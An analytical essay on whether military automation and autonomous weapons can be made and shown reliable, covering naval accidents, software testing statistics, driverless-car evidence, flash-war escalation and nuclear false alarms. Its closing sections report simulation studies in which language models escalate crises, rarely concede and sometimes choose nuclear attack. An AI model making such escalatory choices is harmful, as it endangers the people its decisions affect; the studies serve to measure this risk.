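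The Gettysburg's shootdown of an American jet in December 2024 supports both high-reliability theory and Perrow's theory of accidents. Investigators called it entirely avoidable, according to Air Force Times, and a high-reliability theorist would point to the crew's lack of practice with the rest of the strike group. But the shootdown also followed simultaneous trouble with the identification system, data link and radar coverage, the kind of combination Perrow described. This one case does not show that Aegis practice usually fails. An officer quoted by TWZ said that more than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the Navy's sustained combat operations, but nobody has published how many friendly aircraft their crews correctly spared.

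The carrier in the same group, USS Harry S. Truman, was the type of ship on which the high-reliability school had based its argument. U.S. Fleet Forces Command summarised three more accidents during the deployment. In February 2025 the Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said. In April a jet and its tow tractor went overboard while the carrier was turning to evade a ballistic missile, mainly because the jet's brakes failed. Eight days later, the Navy lost another jet when an arresting wire failed. Investigators of that loss found poor maintenance, too few staff and insufficient training, and noted the strain of combat. Nobody died, and flights resumed within hours of the wire failure.

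One bad deployment is too little data to estimate an accident rate, but it suggests that high reliability is harder to maintain on carriers in war than in the operations the Berkeley researchers observed.

### What users could have told the developers

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both theories explain accidents too much by what happens once an armed force is using a system. Many of the important choices, he argues, come years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what the software should do. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that placed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the first stage of design.

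Ding blames the "waterfall" method, in which developers finish each stage before starting the next and users try the system only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. One of his examples is the display on the Vincennes, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in combat on ships with earlier systems, had asked for such an indicator in the 1970s and ended up screaming at his boss about it. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

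Later tests did not make up for this. Just after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, congressional investigators reported that simulated attacks on Aegis ships came from a predictable area and that crews could work out their timing and type. Such tests give a crew little practice at deciding whether it is under attack.

In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its computer lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction for the fault, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. Ding argues that this was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause, and that better discipline in the battery would not have prevented it.

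His account of the destroyer USS John S. McCain challenges the high-reliability school more directly. The ship hit an oil tanker in 2017, and ten sailors died. Its captain was used to running the steering system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of the system's automatic functions. That mode removed built-in safeguards and let several stations take control, which confused the crew. The high-reliability school values experienced people who bypass a procedure when safety requires it, but here the bypass made an accident more likely.

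Ding also describes software that developers changed quickly and that worked. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the U.S. Air Force scheduled flights with a program from Kessel Run, its own software unit. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the developers fixed it within 12 hours, after they had tested the changes on a separate copy and talked to users. The Air Force planned 2,627 flights and evacuated more than 120,000 people.

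The four cases make it plausible that early contact with users prevents accidents, but they do not show how many it prevents. Ding did not compare accident rates across many systems, and Kabul was a single 17-day operation. The mistakes at stake were also different from targeting errors, which can kill people before anyone notices a problem. A scheduling error could have sent an aircraft up without a tanker to refuel it, which might have forced it to land in an unsuitable country. Ding himself doubts that continuous updates suit systems such as nuclear command.

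*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes certifying autonomous weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract, because how well people can oversee a weapon is largely set once it is fielded. Certifying this early would expose a poor design sooner, but a certificate issued before production could not cover later versions of the software.

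### Which conditions survive in war

The successful programmes had several advantages, and military systems share some of them:

| Condition | Submarine hulls, nuclear devices and airliners | Aegis ships and carriers in combat | Cheap attack drones with frequent updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable task | Pressure, heat and gravity stay the same | Ships and crews train for known threats, but each battle differs | Vehicles, disguises and terrain vary |
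| Slow change | Designs last for decades | Hardware lasts, while software updates are becoming more frequent | New software may arrive before crews know the old |
| Frequent feedback | Constant for airliners, rare for nuclear accidents | Daily practice, with fewer real attacks | Many missions, but often no clear view of the result |
| Independent inspection | Usually strong, with lapses | The Navy investigates itself | Depends on the army |
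| Money | Large budgets for each submarine or aircraft | Large budgets for each ship | Little for each drone |
| No hostile opponent | Mostly true | False | False |

Aegis ships and carriers have more of these advantages than critics of military automation sometimes acknowledge, including expensive equipment, professional crews and years to practise. War removes other advantages, especially the freedom to stop. An airline can ground an aircraft with a faulty sensor, but a cruiser defending a carrier may have to keep fighting with a faulty identification system.

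Ding points out that researchers of high-reliability organisations often studied military work in which nobody had to trade safety against other goals, such as flights outside combat. Whether safety competes with other goals may matter as much as whether there is an enemy. The Thresher's shipyard limited its inspection to avoid delaying the boat, and commanders resisted safer nuclear weapons because they wanted to be sure the weapons would work. Both happened in peacetime, so a commander who urgently needs drones at the front will probably accept even more risk.

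Weapons engineers also face an opponent who can adapt, whereas water pressure does not increase when the Navy improves a submarine's welds. An enemy can change its decoys, so last year's test results may no longer apply. Inspection cannot remove this difficulty, though inspectors can find some weaknesses before the enemy does by trying to deceive the weapon themselves.

Frequent feedback is the least essential item on the list. Nuclear weapon engineers had few accidents to learn from, but compensated by understanding exactly how a small number of parts would fail. Developers of image-recognition software have no comparable understanding, so they depend more on feedback from real use.

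### Cheap, numerous and often updated

*Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones* (Salinas and LeVay, 2025) cites estimates that cheap drones cause 60 to 70 percent of casualties in Ukraine. Their success shows that armies will use disposable weapons in huge numbers. But the drones the paper describes have human pilots, so this doesn't show how reliable autonomous versions would be. None of the long safety records comes from a disposable weapon like these.

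Even a very low error rate produces many wrongful attacks over enough missions, so a large fleet has to meet a stricter standard than a small one. But a large fleet also lowers the cost of certification per drone. If a thorough certification costs $50 million and covers 100,000 drones, it adds $500 to the cost of each, which an army might well accept. If developers change the software every month and the army certifies each version, the yearly cost is $600 million, or $6,000 for each of the 100,000 drones it buys that year. An army that has chosen drones because they are cheap will be tempted to skip most of those checks.

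Refusing to update a system's software would be dangerous too. The soldiers at Dhahran died while a correction already existed, and nuclear weapons with known weaknesses stayed in service for two decades. A drone fleet that was never updated would keep attacking any new bus model that its software mistook for a truck.

SUBSAFE is a model for a possible compromise, because the Navy applied its strictest rules only to the few parts that keep a submarine from sinking. Drone designers could do the same for the arming lock, map boundary, time limit and attack cap, and put them on a separate computer that the recognition software cannot alter. Engineers would rarely change those parts and would recertify them after each change. Developers could then update the recognition software often, after testing each version on a separate copy, as Kessel Run did.

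This would apply the methods with the best records to the safeguards they suit, such as a cap on attacks, which is simple enough to inspect. But the engineering of submarines, nuclear devices and airliners offers no tested way to make a machine recognise a truck reliably.

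## Whether reliability in war can be shown before use

Engineers can measure how often software misidentifies a truck even if they cannot explain how it recognises one. Cummings's proposal to certify weapons depends on such measurements. An army needs enough trials to reveal rare errors, and those trials must resemble the war in which it will use the weapon. It can often run enough trials, but making them realistic is much harder.

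### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an army wants to show that a drone wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless vehicles. A thousand trials without a wrongful attack would prove little, because a drone that errs once in 10,000 would pass that test nine times in ten.

If a drone errs with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The army wants a drone exactly at the limit to have only a 5 percent chance of passing by luck:

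(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for n gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

To be 95 percent confident that a machine makes a wrongful attack in no more than 1 in 10,000 uses, an army needs about 30,000 trials drawn from the conditions of use, with no wrongful attack in any of them. This figure comes from the statistical rule of three, which divides three by the highest acceptable error rate to give the approximate number of trials needed.

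| Claimed limit on wrongful attacks | Trials needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the human crews in the bus example) | 300 |
| 3 in 10,000 (three independent channels, two-of-three vote) | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (three independent channels, all must agree) | 3,000,000 |

If the drone makes one error during the tests, the army needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the 1 in 10,000 claim. The drone also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. A drone with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 will fail the 30,000-trial test 19 times in 20. To pass nine times in ten, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 285,000.

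Shared flaws take far more testing to rule out. In the earlier example, a flaw shared by a fleet of 1,000 drones made all of them attack in 1 operation out of 1,000. Sending the whole fleet out on one afternoon tests for the drones' separate errors 1,000 times, but tests for the shared flaw only once. To be 95 percent confident that such a flaw shows up in fewer than 1 in 1,000 operations, the army would need 3,000 operations without a failure, each under newly sampled conditions.

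### Software that must almost never fail

Two papers from 1993 are the standard references on the limits of such testing. One, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, about what aviation demands. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see one failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

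Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to test whether developers could save time by extrapolating from the faults they had already removed. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs at first and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after several corrections. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

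Butler and Finelli also describe an exception that matters for weapons. A flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight gives it at least 360,000 chances to fail. A system that makes one decision a day has far fewer. If testers could run it at ten decisions a second, they could check the same reliability target in about 16 months. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real systems would allow this, partly because someone has to establish whether each answer is correct.

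A drone that judges a hundred vehicles on a mission is closer to this exception than to an airliner, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 is far less strict than one in a billion. Running 30,000 trials takes 50 minutes in a simulator that shows the drone ten vehicles a second, or 300 days on a test range with 100 vehicles a day. Butler and Finelli's result therefore rules out testing a weapon to the airliner standard, but not to a standard near the one soldiers may set.

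Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who later helped calculate the benefit of voting, reached a similar conclusion about very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester can infer from a perfect record. If the tester has no other reason to trust a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

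t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure, and a 1 in 10 chance of running for another 9,000.

Correcting faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often are found first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the developers increased the total testing time nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A correction can introduce a new and possibly worse fault, and only a long run without failure can show that it did not.

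### Evidence other than tests

Someone with good reasons to trust a program beforehand needs fewer tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered several possible reasons and found that each had limits.

A developer's past record is only weak evidence that its next weapon will be reliable. If a company has built ten weapons that all met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the eleventh will miss its target is 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. That is far too high to support a claim that errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000. The eleventh weapon may also differ from the others in important ways, and engineers have no good measure of how similar two programs are.

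A long service history is stronger evidence, but armies can collect it only by using the weapon, and it can still mislead. For example, American telephone switches were reportedly out of service for no more than three minutes per year until a large outage in January 1990.

Mathematical proof can show that a program does what its specification requires. This works well for a limit on attacks, because engineers can write an exact rule, such as requiring the weapon to hold fire after five attacks until a person approves more. No one can write an equally exact specification of how an army truck looks in every possible image. A proof also does not show that the specification fits the world, so a drone whose software is proven to keep it inside a map boundary can still leave the permitted area if an enemy fakes its navigation signal.

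Simple design makes proof and inspection easier, and Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting critical safety functions in small, separate subsystems. Engineers can also avoid depending on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let them assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have other protections.

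Numerical estimates can still be useful despite these limits. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can estimate software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he thinks they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

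### The driverless car comparison

Driverless cars offer the best civilian evidence that software can outperform people at a complicated task in public. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with police records for human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road.

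Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. At intersections, they had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles, according to Waymo. They had been in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, whereas average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Injury crashes of any severity were 82 percent less common.

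An outside study supports the direction of these results but finds a smaller difference for a broader set of crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They needed this subjective step because robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than human drivers'. The difference ranged from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

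Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its cities get little or no snow. The cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows that the cars do better than the average driver, but not that they do better than a careful one. Waymo also pools data from many versions of its software, which could hide for a while that a recent version is worse.

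Even 271 million miles are too few for Waymo to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, Waymo's cars would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show, by the rule of three, that they were safer by this measure.

The record of self-driving cars makes it much more plausible that software can recognise objects and react to them better than people do, even where pedestrians behave unpredictably. It also shows the value of starting in a narrow operating area and extending it city by city. An army could similarly approve a drone first for open farmland in daylight.

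Self-driving cars have other advantages that weapons lack. Waymo's cars drive millions of ordinary miles every week, on roads that nobody designed to deceive them. A crash is usually obvious, but an army may never learn who was in a burnt-out vehicle. Cities also have long records of human crashes and mileage to compare the cars against, while armies have no count of how often soldiers correctly held fire.

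Most of the evidence also came after Waymo had put the cars into service. Before each release, the company relies on simulations, other tests and a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. Its record therefore shows that developers can prove reliability through careful use, but it is weaker evidence that they can prove it beforehand. If an army learns how reliable a weapon is in the same way, the weapon's errors will kill people while the army is still measuring how often they happen.

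### Why a test range is a poor sample of war

The rule of three applies only if the trials are drawn from the conditions of use. Waymo can test its cars on the streets of Phoenix before it opens a service there, but an army may not know where its next war will be. If it tests a drone in the wrong terrain, a large number of successful trials can make the drone seem more reliable than it will be in combat.

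Suppose 1 in 100 civilian vehicles in a war zone looks unlike anything in the tests, perhaps because a family has tied mattresses over the windows, and the drone attacks 1 in 10 of these. It will wrongly attack 10 in every 10,000 civilian vehicles, even if it made no errors in 30,000 trials with ordinary vehicles. Ten times as many trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

Some civilian behaviour is so rare that a random test sample will probably miss it. If something like the girls in Kunar cutting grass on a ridge occurs in 1 encounter out of 100,000, a random sample of 30,000 encounters has only a 26 percent chance of including it. One such situation hardly changes the average error rate, but a war contains thousands of different ones, and testers can stage only those they think of.

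An enemy can also change its decoys after the tests, and will keep whichever ones work. Armies can hire people to invent new tricks during the tests. Testing this way measures how hard the drone is to fool, but not how often an enemy will succeed.

Software updates also limit how long a result stays valid. Each version is a new program, so strictly the count starts again. The army could test the new version on the same 30,000 recorded scenes within an hour. But once developers have seen which scenes caused errors and adjusted the software, those scenes are closer to training material than to a test. Keeping some scenes secret from the developers reduces this problem.

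Simulation can supply enormous numbers of trials, but those trials may not represent the real war. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that fast computers had made very extensive testing feasible, and that the more important question had become whether testers could trust the simulator and the method for deciding which answers were correct. If there is a 10 percent chance that a simulator omits something important about the war, even a billion runs without a failure cannot by themselves justify much more than 90 percent confidence in the machine's reliability.

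An army could get better samples by running the recognition software during real missions without letting it fire. The software would record what it would have attacked, and people would decide as usual. The samples would include real terrain and real civilians, at no extra risk to those civilians, but they would not include an enemy trying to fool the software, because the enemy would have no reason to do so until the software controlled weapons. Analysts would also need to establish what each vehicle really was.

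Combat use without such records proves little about reliability. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of military AI, notes that Israeli start-ups advertise their systems as "battle-tested", although the public cannot see the evaluations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that governments might seek out conflicts in which to test their weapons.

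The sampling problem is smallest for weapons with a narrow class of targets, such as radar-hunting drones, because their developers can use recordings of real radar signals. It is greatest for software that advises leaders on whether to go to war. Assaad and Williams write in *Technology and tactics* (2026) that realistic tests of military AI may be impossible until people have acted on its output and felt the consequences. No government can run 30,000 trial crises, and the few real ones differ too much to count as repeated trials.

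A reliability claim should therefore state the conditions under which it holds. *Software for Dependable Systems* (US National Research Council, 2007) states that no system can be dependable under all conditions. For a drone, such a claim might be that it errs less than once in 10,000 times in daylight, on farmland, against the vehicles and decoys known in March. A commander could use that claim but would have to notice when the conditions no longer applied.

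### Right once and right every time

Even a well-chosen test can overstate reliability if it shows the software each object only once, because a drone classifies the same object repeatedly as it approaches. If a drone mistakes a bus for an army truck in 1 of every 1,000 looks, takes 100 looks, and attacks after a single error, it would attack almost one bus in ten, assuming the errors are independent. Requiring several looks in a row to agree would prevent most of these attacks, but it would not help with a bus that the drone misidentifies from every angle. Testers therefore need to show the software each vehicle many times and record which errors persist.

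AI models can still have trouble with things that people see easily. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested general-purpose models on 2,876 short visual questions that ordinary people can answer. The questions covered tasks such as reading text in images and visual tracking, and the models showed consistent weaknesses. A program built to detect trucks is more specialised, so these results do not predict how often it would fail.

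### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon has cut the staff who check American tests from outside the weapons programmes. Its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews test plans for major weapons and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size.

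The armed forces conduct the trials themselves, so the order did not directly reduce how many they can run. But it left fewer people to ask whether those trials resembled combat, and the 2026 push to deploy AI faster gives the programmes more reason to accept convenient tests.

### Soldiers are not certified either

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that no army tests a soldier on 30,000 vehicles before sending him to a checkpoint. Critics who demand proof from machines that they never demand from people may keep a worse decision-maker in place. Littlewood and Strigini argue similarly that in robotic surgery, a moderately dependable machine can reduce the risk where people are known to fail often.

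The reply is right that a weapon replacing soldiers does not have to meet the limits for airliners. If soldiers wrongly attack 1 in 100 harmless vehicles, 300 trials without a wrongful attack would be enough to show that the machine does better under the conditions tested. Delay can also lead to deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which found that introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

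But RAND's calculation starts with cars that are already safer, while the army would have to show that its drone is safer. To do that, it would have to test its soldiers too. Suppose crews make one error per 100 vehicles and a drone makes one per 200. The army would need to test each on about 4,700 vehicles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If both made errors a hundredth as often, it would need about 470,000 vehicles for each. Under this reply, the burden of proof therefore remains and applies equally to both sides.

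An army also has reason to test a machine more thoroughly than any one soldier. If it misses a fault in a software version, 10,000 drones may have that fault, whereas a misjudged recruit is one bad soldier whom others may notice and restrain. Officers are also familiar with people's failings, so they know to rotate tired crews, but soldiers' errors are still not rare.

An army can reduce what it has to prove in advance by deploying only a few machines at first. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that society could accept less strict requirements for some systems early in their working life, by deciding openly what risk is acceptable. With 20 drones in the first month instead of 10,000, an undiscovered flaw could cause only a small fraction of the harm, and the army could halt the deployment if the drones began attacking buses.

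## Whether machine speed makes escalation more likely

However many times an army tests its own drones, it cannot test them against enemy drones whose software it has never seen. Two weapons that each follow sensible rules may react to each other in ways neither side intended. If both react within seconds, they could fight a battle before either government has decided whether to fight. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a widespread worry that military AI will lead to such "flash wars".

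### How two reliable weapons can start a battle

Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed robot boats. Both navies program their boats never to fire first but to return fire at once, and both test this rule thousands of times without finding an error. Then an electrical fault makes a gun on one boat fire a single shot. An opposing boat detects the shot and fires back, the first boat returns that fire, and the exchange continues. Every shot after the first follows the rules, so an investigator who examined each boat separately would find only the faulty gun.

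How long the exchange lasts depends on r, the probability that each act draws a response. The accidental shot is the first act. It leads to a second with probability r, to a third with probability r × r, and so on. The average number of acts is therefore

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If r is 0.5, an accidental shot leads to 2 acts on average, counting the shot itself. If r is 0.95, it leads to 20, and about 1 accident in 160 leads to 100 or more. The exchange can also spread to more boats. If two boats might respond to each act, both with a probability of 0.6, each act draws 1.2 responses on average, and the fighting tends to grow until the boats run out of ammunition or someone stops them.

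The formula does not include speed, so two sides that took a day over each reply would also average 20 acts if r stayed at 0.95. But r would probably fall, because within a day someone would ask what had happened. If the boats reply every two seconds, an exchange of 20 acts lasts 38 seconds, so a crew that needs a minute to halt its weapons could not stop it in time.

A forced pause works by lowering r. Suppose every boat must wait for an officer to look at the recording, and half the time the officer recognises an accident and holds fire. Then r falls from 0.95 to 0.475, and the average falls from 20 acts to 1.9. Even officers who hold fire only one time in ten would lower the average to about 7. Halving the number of accidental shots would only halve the total number of acts.

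The officers may have little information. A Breaking Defense article about a tabletop game set in the South China Sea notes that remote control "sharply limits what human operators can perceive" even when the link works.

One navy can get much of this reduction by acting alone. If only the navy whose gun misfired makes its boats wait for an officer, the average falls from 20 acts to about 3.6. But its boats may come under fire while they wait, and an enemy who knew about the pause could exploit it.

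### The flash crash and Knight Capital

In stock markets, programs react to one another faster than people can. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, with American share prices already falling, an investor used a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts that track the value of many shares. The program based its selling pace on the previous minute's trading volume and ignored the price.

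High-speed trading firms' programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. Within 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the regulators' report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The investor's program treated this high volume as a sign of a busy market and sold even faster. The programs together drove the price down even though each did what its designers intended.

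An automatic safeguard on the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which the markets recovered, according to the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Some shares had meanwhile traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Nobody could have investigated the cause in five seconds, so a pause can sometimes break a chain of reactions without any human judgment.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a different kind of failure on August 1, 2012. It had installed new software incorrectly, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* issued by the SEC, the American stock-market regulator. The mistake activated an old, defective function that could not recognise when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff made the problem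 worse by removing the new software from the machines on which it worked properly. The SEC put the firm's loss at more than $460 million.

Knight's loss shows how much damage a single faulty system can do when people are slow to stop it. It is weaker evidence about escalation, because the fault would have continued even if other firms' programs had not reacted. The flash crash is the closer parallel to the robot boats.

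After the flash crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on automatic pauses for individual shares. Under the first version, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. These pauses work because an exchange can stop everyone at the same moment, so no trader loses by stopping. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, as they did in 2010.

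No authority can make two hostile navies stop fighting the way an exchange can halt trading. A navy that stops firing has only the enemy's word that the enemy will stop too, and a sinking can't be cancelled like a trade. Traders also share an interest in a working market, while a government at war may want its enemy's forces to collapse.

### Three false alarms of nuclear attack

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers then checked the satellites and radars that fed the warning system, found no sign of missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

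On June 3, 1980, screens again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. A cheap faulty chip had put 2s into messages that should have reported 0 missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. The fault returned three days later.

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Soviet ground radars showed nothing, but missiles would not yet have come into their view. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

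The two American alarms are good evidence that redundancy works. The sensors were separate from the equipment that failed, so they did not share its fault. A program could have made the same comparison, and a rule against retaliating without confirmation from the sensors would have prevented a launch both times.

Petrov's case is better evidence for human judgment, because his second channel could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. He relied on his understanding of how a nuclear war would probably begin. A programmer could have written a rule to discount warnings of small attacks, but only by anticipating the problem.

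Luck also helped. The changing numbers in 1980 made a fault easy to suspect, whereas the 1979 scenario was designed to look like an attack. Petrov later said he had never been certain, and another officer might have passed the warning on. Three successes are also weak evidence of how reliable such checks are. By the calculation used for drone trials, checks that failed in 63 percent of alarms would still have a 5 percent chance of working in all three.

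Two warning systems can also trigger alerts in each other. If the Soviet Union had detected the American aircraft taking off in 1979, it might have put its own forces on alert, which American sensors could then have detected. In fact, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter in a message a few days later, when both governments knew that no attack had taken place.

Modern systems may make a check like the one in 1979 harder. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, writes that automated systems would probably combine data from several sensors before a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula reached a person. This speeds up the warning, but officers who see only the combined result may not notice that one sensor disagrees with the others.

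### Wargames before 2026

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous weapons. In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea faced a China that dominated the region. The speed of the autonomous weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. But the fighting in the game later killed people, and she says the first deaths "really raised the temperature". In the chain calculation, this means r rose during the game.

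The players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. Deterrence and safety conflict here, because a government that wants to deter a deliberate attack has to convince its enemy that r is high, but a high r also prolongs any exchange that starts by accident.

The study, which RAND calls exploratory, shows that people can lose control of machines whose settings they chose themselves. It used only one game, so it cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

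Later experiments had large language models make the decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now obsolete. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each controlled a fictional nation for 14 turns, choosing among 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

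All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and some runs had sudden jumps in escalation that the researchers could not predict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions there, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time. The study had no human players for comparison.

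*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, play out a crisis between the United States and China, then had three models simulate teams in the same crisis. In the second half of the game, an American AI weapon misfires and kills Chinese militia members, so the scenario is unusually close to the robot-boat example.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. The models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Holding fire unless fired upon prevents a deliberate first shot but does not end an exchange that begins by accident.

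GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. The simulated teams also behaved much the same whether the researchers described their members as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Real commanders differ far more, so these simulations are poor predictors of what a particular leader would do.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

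In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. In each turn, both sides secretly chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced learned that it was unintended.

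In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a simulated accident turned a lesser step by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but in 329 turns none made a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

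The results also depended on which models faced each other. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to nuclear use. Testing GPT-5.2 only against itself would have misled testers about how it behaves against another company's model. An army that tests its software only against copies of that software runs the same risk.

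Deadlines seemed to matter even more. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

### Later tests of the same question

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

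Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne's counted whole games, while the other counted single answers. The two sides in Payne's games together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in 47 percent of games. That is half the rate Payne observed, so something else must also have contributed to the gap.

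The instructions given to AI players may partly explain why they escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, with AI players that set their own goals. The states avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis led to nuclear use. They stress that they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which may also help explain the earlier restraint.

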